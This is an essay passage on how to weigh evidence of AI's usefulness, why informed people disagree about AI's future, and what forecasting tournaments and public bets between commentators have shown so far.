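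Some people use AI because their employer tells them to. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees that regular AI use was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. An employee under this rule may open a chatbot every day whether or not it helps.

Firms may also adopt AI because they fear falling behind. That can be sensible, since a firm that waits until the benefits are certain may need another year to learn to use the tools. But the purchase is then partly a bet on future models, so it is weaker evidence of how useful the current ones are.

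Prices may be too low to cover the supplier's costs. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than the company expected. The heavy use suggests subscribers valued the product, but it doesn't show that they would have paid enough to cover the cost of providing it.

Novelty can also raise adoption figures, because a survey of use in the past two weeks counts someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up. But novelty can't explain all of the growth. JPMorganChase found in payment records that small businesses had moved from sporadic to consistent use.

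### Why little has changed at most firms

Sceptics can point out that few firms report large effects from AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Similarly, Tabarrok reports that in 95.7% of responses to the Census Bureau last winter, firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

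These answers are weak evidence about capability, because people can get little from a very capable tool if they seldom use it. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and AI makes them twice as fast for 1.5 of those hours. They do 41.5 hours' worth of work, a gain of just under 4%. If AI makes them only 25% faster, the gain is less than 1%, which would be hard to notice amid a business's normal fluctuations. Employment is an even worse measure, since a firm may use the extra time to serve more customers with the same number of staff.

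The dispute is then about why people use AI so little. Sceptics say it isn't good enough to use more. Enthusiasts say firms need time to adapt, and often cite the history of electricity.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Edison's first power stations opened in New York and London in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. It took about two more decades for that share to reach half.

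Factory owners had built their plants around a single steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. They gained much more by giving each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But few wanted to abandon a building that still worked. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

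Anyone who judged electricity in 1900 by its effect on factory output would have badly underestimated it. But a slow start doesn't show that a technology will eventually matter, because disappointing technologies also start slowly. Electric power also became cheaper and motors improved, so even electricity's delay came partly from the technology itself.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies lessons from such histories to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because progress has to pass through several stages, and different things limit the speed of each. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. A new model may be able to draft contracts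 on the day of its release, but a software company still has to connect it to law firms' documents, and each firm has to decide who will check the drafts and what junior lawyers will do instead.

Other obstacles have little to do with reorganisation:

- **Liability:** a hospital answers for the mistakes of the AI it uses, and the cost of errors raises the success rate it needs.
- **Regulation:** a model may be able to prepare a prescription, but the law usually requires a licensed person to authorise it.
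- **Integration:** an agent can't settle insurance claims until someone gives it access to the insurer's records and payment system.
- **Trust:** a manager may want to see months of good results before handing over important work.

Enthusiasts shouldn't dismiss all of these obstacles to adoption as friction. If an insurer refuses to cover unsupervised AI work because it has seen too many errors, the refusal is evidence about reliability. Hospitals also have good reason to test software before relying on it. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two thirds of cases when researchers checked it.

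### Does software spread faster than machinery?

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is easier to adopt than electricity was, because firms don't have to rebuild their factories to use it. An employee can start using AI in a browser within minutes. AI can also help with its own adoption, since an agent can write some of the code that connects it to a firm's systems. JPMorganChase concluded that AI was spreading among small businesses at an "unprecedented" speed compared with electricity, personal computers and the internet.

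New technologies also tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, so we can roughly compare their rates of adoption using log-odds, as we did earlier for METR's time horizons. As electric motors went from 5% to 50% of factory power in 20 years, their log-odds rose by about 0.15 a year. The log-odds that an American firm uses AI rose by about 0.5 a year between November 2025 and October 2026, more than three times as fast. Daily use of generative AI at work went from about 9% to 12% of workers in the year to November 2025, a rise in log-odds of about 0.3, which is twice the yearly rate for factory motors.

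But the share of factory power measures how much work the motors did, while a firm or worker can count as an AI user after using it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to the claim that generative AI has spread unusually fast. They note that about 40% of American adults were using it in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The executives' 1.5 hours would be just under 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1899. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that people start using AI faster than factories adopted motors, but it doesn't yet show that they reorganise their work any faster.

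### Better evidence of usefulness

Continued use is better evidence than first use, especially if people keep using the tool after their employer stops tracking it. Renewal at a price that covers the supplier's costs is better still, because it rules out a subsidy and makes novelty an unlikely explanation. A firm may still renew out of habit, or because the AI comes as part of an office package it needs anyway. The developers who refused to work without AI in METR's second trial clearly valued it, but a strong preference doesn't show how much time they saved.

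Measured output is the most direct evidence of usefulness, if the comparison is fair. In the McKinsey survey that Benaich cites, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but only 37% credited it with any increase in operating profit. Even the 37% figure is based on respondents' opinions of what would have happened without AI.

Another problem with comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is that they may differ in other ways. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more widely tended to do better commercially. But the OECD's *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* found that part of the productivity advantage of firms using AI and other advanced technologies reflected the skills and technology they also had. A well-run firm with good data might have outperformed its rivals without AI.

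Giving access at random, as Anthropic did in its trial with social scientists, avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which outputs the researchers count.

### Programmers and engineers

Occupations that look equally suited to AI can use it to very different degrees. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares theoretical exposure with observed exposure. Theoretical exposure is based on rating each task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Observed exposure measures how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude, and gives more weight to tasks they hand over completely.

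Theoretical exposure is 94% for computing and mathematical occupations and 85% for architecture and engineering. But according to Euronews (2026), observed exposure is 38% of the theoretical figure in computing and mathematics and 5% in architecture and engineering. This means people use Claude for about 36 of every 100 tasks in computing and mathematics and about four in architecture and engineering.

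A sceptic would infer that the theoretical ratings are wrong. Designing a bridge involves drawings, site conditions and judgement that a rating of written task descriptions can easily miss. The Economic Index survey gives this view some support. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, and often said AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the situation.

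An enthusiast would infer that engineers could use AI much more than they do. Programmers can test an agent's code within seconds and undo mistakes, whereas engineers work in specialised design software, may have to sign the plans personally, and can't test a bridge design by building it to see whether it collapses. The ratings also have some predictive value overall, since tasks rated 1 account for 68% of Claude's use and tasks rated 0 for only 3%, but they could still be inaccurate for engineering.

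Anthropic says the gap between theoretical and actual use may exist both because some tasks are beyond current models and because others are slow to change, due to legal constraints or the need for particular software. Some of the gap may also come from the measurement, because Anthropic can't see engineers' use of other companies' models or of AI built into their design programs.

The timing of any increase in AI use would help show who is right. If engineers start using AI much more when a better model appears in the same software under the same rules, capability was probably limiting their use. If their use jumps when the software adds an agent that runs on an existing model, or when insurers agree to cover its work, the enthusiasts were right that the model could already do more than engineers were asking of it.

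## Why does new evidence often fail to bring the two sides together?

Sceptics and enthusiasts can accept the same evidence and still disagree, even when they are trying to answer the same questions. Both accept, for example, that AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, but they disagree about what such systems will be able to do next. Sometimes one side is refusing to listen, but two people can also reason correctly from the same result and end up further apart than before.

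### When rational people must agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people cannot "agree to disagree". They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and correctly update on the evidence each sees, which may differ. Their new estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. If these conditions hold, the two estimates must be equal.

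Suppose a programmer and a lawyer both start at 50% that a new model can draft usable contracts. The programmer sees evidence that is four times as likely if the model can do it as if it can't, and moves to 80%. The lawyer sees evidence that is half as likely if the model can do it, and moves to 33%. They tell each other only these two numbers. Since each knows that the other started at 50%, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two sets of evidence are independent, both should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 4 and then by ½, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

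People who argue about AI rarely start with the same prior. Williams, for example, starts with a presumption against very fast transformation. Others start from the trend of recent years and think a sudden slowdown would need explaining. Aumann's theorem doesn't show that either prior is irrational.

Their estimates are seldom common knowledge either. Most people never state a number, and those who do may not have a settled one. Rewording the same definition in a survey can move expert forecasts of AGI by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND. People who think an opponent's number is insincere, or just a feeling, can't infer from it what evidence the opponent has.

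In *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, a September 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen and the psychologist Steven Pinker tried and failed to agree on a ranking of Alfred Hitchcock's films. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which is about the probability of factual claims, because a ranking of films is partly a matter of taste. Some disputes about whether AI is useful are similar, because people weigh successes and failures differently.

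### Should equally informed people compromise?

Philosophers call someone as well informed and as good at reasoning as you an epistemic peer, and have asked what you should do when a peer reaches a different answer. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who have been equally accurate in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own figure. Adam Elga similarly argues that you should give a peer's view as much weight as your own, because you have no independent reason to think the mistake is theirs.

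Thomas Kelly replied that this approach neglects the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person reads it correctly while the other mistakenly arrives at 80%. If both move to 50%, the first gives up a correct answer because of someone else's error. Kelly first argued that the person who had reasoned well could keep their original estimate. He later accepted that a peer's opinion counts as some evidence, which people should weigh together with the original evidence.

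Compromise makes most sense when there is a record of who has usually been right. In disputes about AI, the two sides often don't regard each other as peers. Elga noticed this problem in moral disputes such as abortion, where opponents usually disagree on many related questions too. An enthusiast who thinks a sceptic has misread the benchmarks, productivity trials and adoption figures won't regard the sceptic as equally reliable, and the sceptic will think the same of the enthusiast. Each is then using the disputed opinions to dismiss the other. Christensen proposes judging the other person's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the dispute, such as their record on earlier questions.

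Better information and clearer definitions reduce disagreement but don't remove it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

### One result, two correct updates

Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that AI will automate most office work within ten years. They then learn that AI has reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as it did in July 2025. Bayes' rule tells each of them how far to move:

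new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The first person thinks olympiad problems demand the kind of general reasoning that office work also needs, and that the result is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This person's odds rise from 1 to 8, a probability of 89%. The second person thinks developers could win gold by training on problems with checkable answers, whether or not AI is any good at office work, and gives the result a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. This person's odds rise only to 1.33, a probability of 57%.

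The two people agreed before the result and both updated correctly, but they are now 32 percentage points apart. The second person would need about seven independent results of the same strength to reach 89%. But results in mathematics are not independent. Once a model has proved one difficult theorem, a second proof is less surprising, so a sceptic may reasonably treat a hundred theorems as little more than one piece of evidence about office work.

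Someone who starts with a low prior of 1% and accepts the likelihood ratio of eight moves only to about 7%. Five independent results of that strength would move the same person to 99.7%, so evidence can overcome even a very low prior if people agree about how strong it is. But someone who thinks olympiad gold was equally likely whether or not AI is going to automate office work has a likelihood ratio of one and should not move at all. The useful question for that person is how likely the result would have been if AI were not going to do so.

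People can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed research, and both groups said they had become more convinced of their own view. Psychologists call this belief polarisation and have often treated it as a sign of bias. In 2014 Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that it can be rational if people disagree about another factor that affects what the evidence means.

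For example, suppose a company builds a new model and won't let outsiders test it. Two people agree on how likely a refusal is in each case:

| | If the model is a major advance | If it is a disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| A company worried about misuse would refuse | 60% | 20% |
| A company worried about its image would refuse | 20% | 60% |

The first person starts out 60% confident that the model is a major advance, and is 90% sure that the company's main worry is misuse. The second starts at 40%, and is 90% sure that the company's main worry is its image. After the refusal, the first person's confidence rises to 78% and the second's falls to 22%. More news about secret models would push them further apart, but they might converge if they learned how the company's earlier secret models had performed once outsiders tested them.

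Jern and colleagues showed that polarisation can be rational, but that doesn't mean it is rational in any particular dispute. People also polarise because they look harder for faults in evidence they dislike.

### What experts disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where experts' arguments about AI diverge. They studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and company leaders. Two language models independently broke down the guests' statements about AI's risks and effects into 1,943 conclusions and their premises, and a third model combined the results.

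The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, definitions, and judgements of value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the pair had settled their other differences. If disagreements arose at random, each type's share of the roots would match its share of the premises. For two of the debates, the shares were:

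| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The small remainder concerned definitions. The guests talked about facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed over them. For instance, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They differed over whether the gains would be widely shared, whether the labour market would recover without government help, and what society owes people who lose out.

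Values mattered more in a third debate, about AI and human relationships, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the AI companion company Replika, said that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measured reductions but doubted that a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. This debate was too small to show reliably that values play a larger part in it than expected.

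Many supposed opponents weren't contradicting each other. The models found conflicting conclusions in 82% of the optimist–pessimist pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of the pairs on jobs and 26% on relationships.

These findings fit the olympiad example, in which both people accept the result but differ over what causes success at mathematics and at office work. But the study is about the risks and effects of AI, not its capability. Podcast guests also tend to know the technology well, whereas people who use different systems may disagree about plain facts, such as whether AI can edit a large program. The method depends on language models to infer what speakers left unsaid, since 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Value judgements were the most likely to go unstated, so they are also the easiest for the models to miss or misread.

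### Motives and selective attention

Each side attributes the other's stubbornness to its interests. AI companies have a reason to overstate what their systems can do, because impressive claims attract customers and investors. Critics who have spent years publicly arguing that language models can't reason may lose standing if they admit that the models now can. Enthusiasts who have staked their reputations on rapid progress may also lose standing if they admit they were wrong.

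These accusations intensified in the autumn of 2026. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of serving left-wing or globalist agendas, or of helping to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks to serve their own interests. Each camp was therefore telling the public that the other had financial motives.

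Having something to gain from a claim can explain why someone makes it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis made fun of people who assume that their opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how they came to be so silly. He called this mistake "Bulverism". If OpenAI publishes a proof that a computer can check, the company's wish to raise money doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

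Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose a company would announce a breakthrough 95% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it didn't. Someone who thought a breakthrough was 50% likely should raise that to only 61% after the announcement. If an independent tester would report a breakthrough 90% of the time when it is real and 10% when it isn't, the same person should move to 90% after the tester's report. For the same reason, admissions against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though it had a strong incentive to publish a higher figure.

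In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) tests the theory that companies warn about dangerous AI to advertise its power, distract people from present harms, or get rules that shut out smaller rivals. To see whether people without these motives share the concern, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also finds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the profit motive didn't create the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is true, since researchers without company ties can also be wrong.

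Selective attention can keep people disagreeing even when none of them has anything to gain. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Alexander, Pinker, Gary Marcus and others exchanged emails about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had real abilities and made real blunders. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities, while Pinker and Marcus were among those more impressed by the blunders.

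Social media makes agreement harder because people share the most extreme successes and failures. A system that handles a billion requests a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes a million mistakes a day, while one that gets 99.9% wrong at the same volume still has a million successes. Any of these could go viral. A viral clip therefore shows that something can happen, but it is almost no evidence of how often it does.

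### Alexander and Pinker, autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker had called many predictions of AI catastrophe preposterous, and Alexander had co-written "AI 2027", a scenario in which a superintelligent AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he thought such debates reward clever put-downs and the audience's existing opinions. He asked whether it wouldn't be better to bet on verifiable predictions than on who sways a crowd. Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

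Most of the exchange is about whether AI could destroy humanity, but the first of Pinker's four arguments is about capability. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans.

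Part of the disagreement is factual. Alexander says the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills. Researchers have found similar patterns in people and other animals. If he is right, ability in AI is more general than Pinker's description suggests. But abilities can improve together and still be very unequal. A model might go from 50% to 99% in mathematics while going from 10% to 20% in running a project. Alexander could correctly point to its improvement at both, and Pinker to the fact that it was still good at only one.

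Alexander and Pinker disagree partly about what the word "intelligence" means, but they also apply different standards of evidence, a difference that no new model will settle. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange. Alexander thinks a rough number is better than none, while Pinker wants a reason to believe that the number measures something.

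The forecasts are the easiest part of the disagreement to check, and on capability Alexander's have been more accurate than Pinker's. In 2022 GPT-3 couldn't reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and they did. He says Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but the length of software tasks that leading models could complete kept doubling. These results don't refute Pinker's general view of intelligence, which never implied that a language model couldn't add, but anyone who relied on that view in 2022 would have been badly surprised by the next four years.

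Alexander expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so before AI reaches human level. That is a fair reply to someone who says progress is about to stop, but he gives no date, so his claim can't be proved wrong any time soon.

"AI 2027" gives dates for its predictions. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote, and acknowledges that it was the forecasters' single most likely year, with their median dates somewhat later. An event can fail to happen in its most likely year without discrediting the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance of superintelligence in 2027 and another gave 2%. If superintelligence doesn't arrive that year, someone who had trusted them equally should lower their trust in the first only from 50% to 45%.

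The exchange didn't bring the two men together, and its tone may have made concessions harder. Alexander wrote that he had proposed the debate because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, not to seek the truth. Pinker apologised for any offence but stood by the word "preposterous". Yet they may be closer on policy than they sound, since Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker could also admit that he had underestimated the models and still reasonably doubt that they will kill everyone, because the two claims are separate.

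### What changed Patel's mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did announce a change of mind in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

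Patel gives several reasons. He had spent three months debating the question. METR had concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. In a single summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most had gone from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth a day, although that measures use, not benefit. But Patel calls the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update". Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models that knew so much about so many fields weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries. In 2026 they began to make such discoveries in mathematics, and Patel could recognise the change because he had already said what the models were failing to do.

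Patel kept the same standard for today's systems. When a reader objected that he used AI every day in a real job and saw nothing of the kind, Patel largely agreed about current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He had argued for a year and a half that the models' weakness at learning limits their usefulness, and he still thinks so.

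His view of cause and effect changed, and he now believes that skill at AI research alone would be enough to accelerate progress. He thinks this research resembles the mathematics AI already excels at, since it rewards persistence and the ability to combine ideas from different fields. It also produces results that a computer can measure, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For someone who believes this, a solved Millennium Prize problem is strong evidence about AI research, while someone who doesn't can accept the same proof and barely change their view.

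Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure and producing data that teaches it. Patel replied with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This answers part of the objection, but researchers still have to choose goals that matter outside the test, and METR found AI much weaker at that kind of judgement.

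Patel's change of mind is not independent evidence that he is right. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", helped with the essay, and a podcaster may gain listeners by making a dramatic prediction. Neither point refutes his argument, just as similar points about companies and critics don't refute theirs. Readers should judge his argument by the evidence he gives rather than by the fact that it persuaded him.

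Others knew about the same results and reached different conclusions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between "AI 2027"'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, their odds differ by a factor of four, half the weight that the first person in the olympiad example gave to a single gold medal. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a serious plan at either probability.

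## What have forecasts, bets and joint studies settled so far?

People who accept the same evidence but disagree about what comes next can test their views by recording predictions. Since 2022, enough people have done this to compare predictions with outcomes. On narrow questions about AI capability, those who expected fast progress have usually been more accurate, though some of the boldest predictions failed. The outcomes have had much less effect on people's views of the long run.

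### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, most of them specialists in one of the risks. The organisers also asked about nearer events, including AI's scores on several benchmarks.

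Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers planned to pay each person $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, according to the recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so for these the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

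The groups remained far apart:

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

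In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of soon being proved wrong. They favour this explanation over the possibility that people update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits the favoured explanation. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

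The tournament's format didn't help either. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones mattered most. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, because he could point to existing work on the problem. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous.

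The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes AI risk very seriously. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other experts might therefore have given quite different answers from those in the table.

Estimates of very small probabilities may not mean much. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested them this way.

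### What had happened by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
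| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave olympiad gold 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or 79%. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so although the experts were less wrong about AI, the odds in their favour should be much lower than 65 to 1.

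The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than took place, and again the experts were further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

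Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the existing trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. Anyone who claims special insight into AI should therefore have to forecast more accurately than that rule.

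The institute also found that the participants who were most accurate about the near future didn't share a view of the long-run risks. The correlation between short-run accuracy and each long-run risk estimate was close to zero. Neither the superforecasters' track record nor the olympiad result is therefore good evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

One reason is that disagreement about extinction was never mainly about the speed of progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to only 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. They could therefore admit that they had badly underestimated AI's capability and remain almost as confident that humanity would survive it.

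The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### Forecasts that were close, and forecasts that were too low

Another group did much better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

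| | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, original version | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
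| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some starting values were out of date because OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model while the survey was open. That made the benchmark forecasts easier than they look. The starting figure for revenue was also old, but this explains only part of the forecasting error. From the correct base of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

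These forecasters were not typical members of the public, as half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, their forecasts were too high only for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Those who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Someone can predict steep gains on benchmarks and still think broad automation is decades away if they think benchmark results are weak evidence of how soon it will come.

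One question had no result. Forecasters had estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its internal risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. A forecast that relies on a company's own rating can become impossible to score if the company changes its rating system.

Cotra, who now works at METR, revised a more recent forecast within two months. On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured for software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

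Cotra had good reasons for the change, although the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. But the March guess could turn out too high. In November METR found that leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Read as a horizon of roughly 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. METR has also changed its tasks since then, so it may never be possible to compare the two forecasts reliably.

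### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeats its questions to see whether people change their minds. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. In response to an early question, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in 2026. The outcome doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but experts who saw a 40% chance of it not happening by 2040 were not expecting it within a year.

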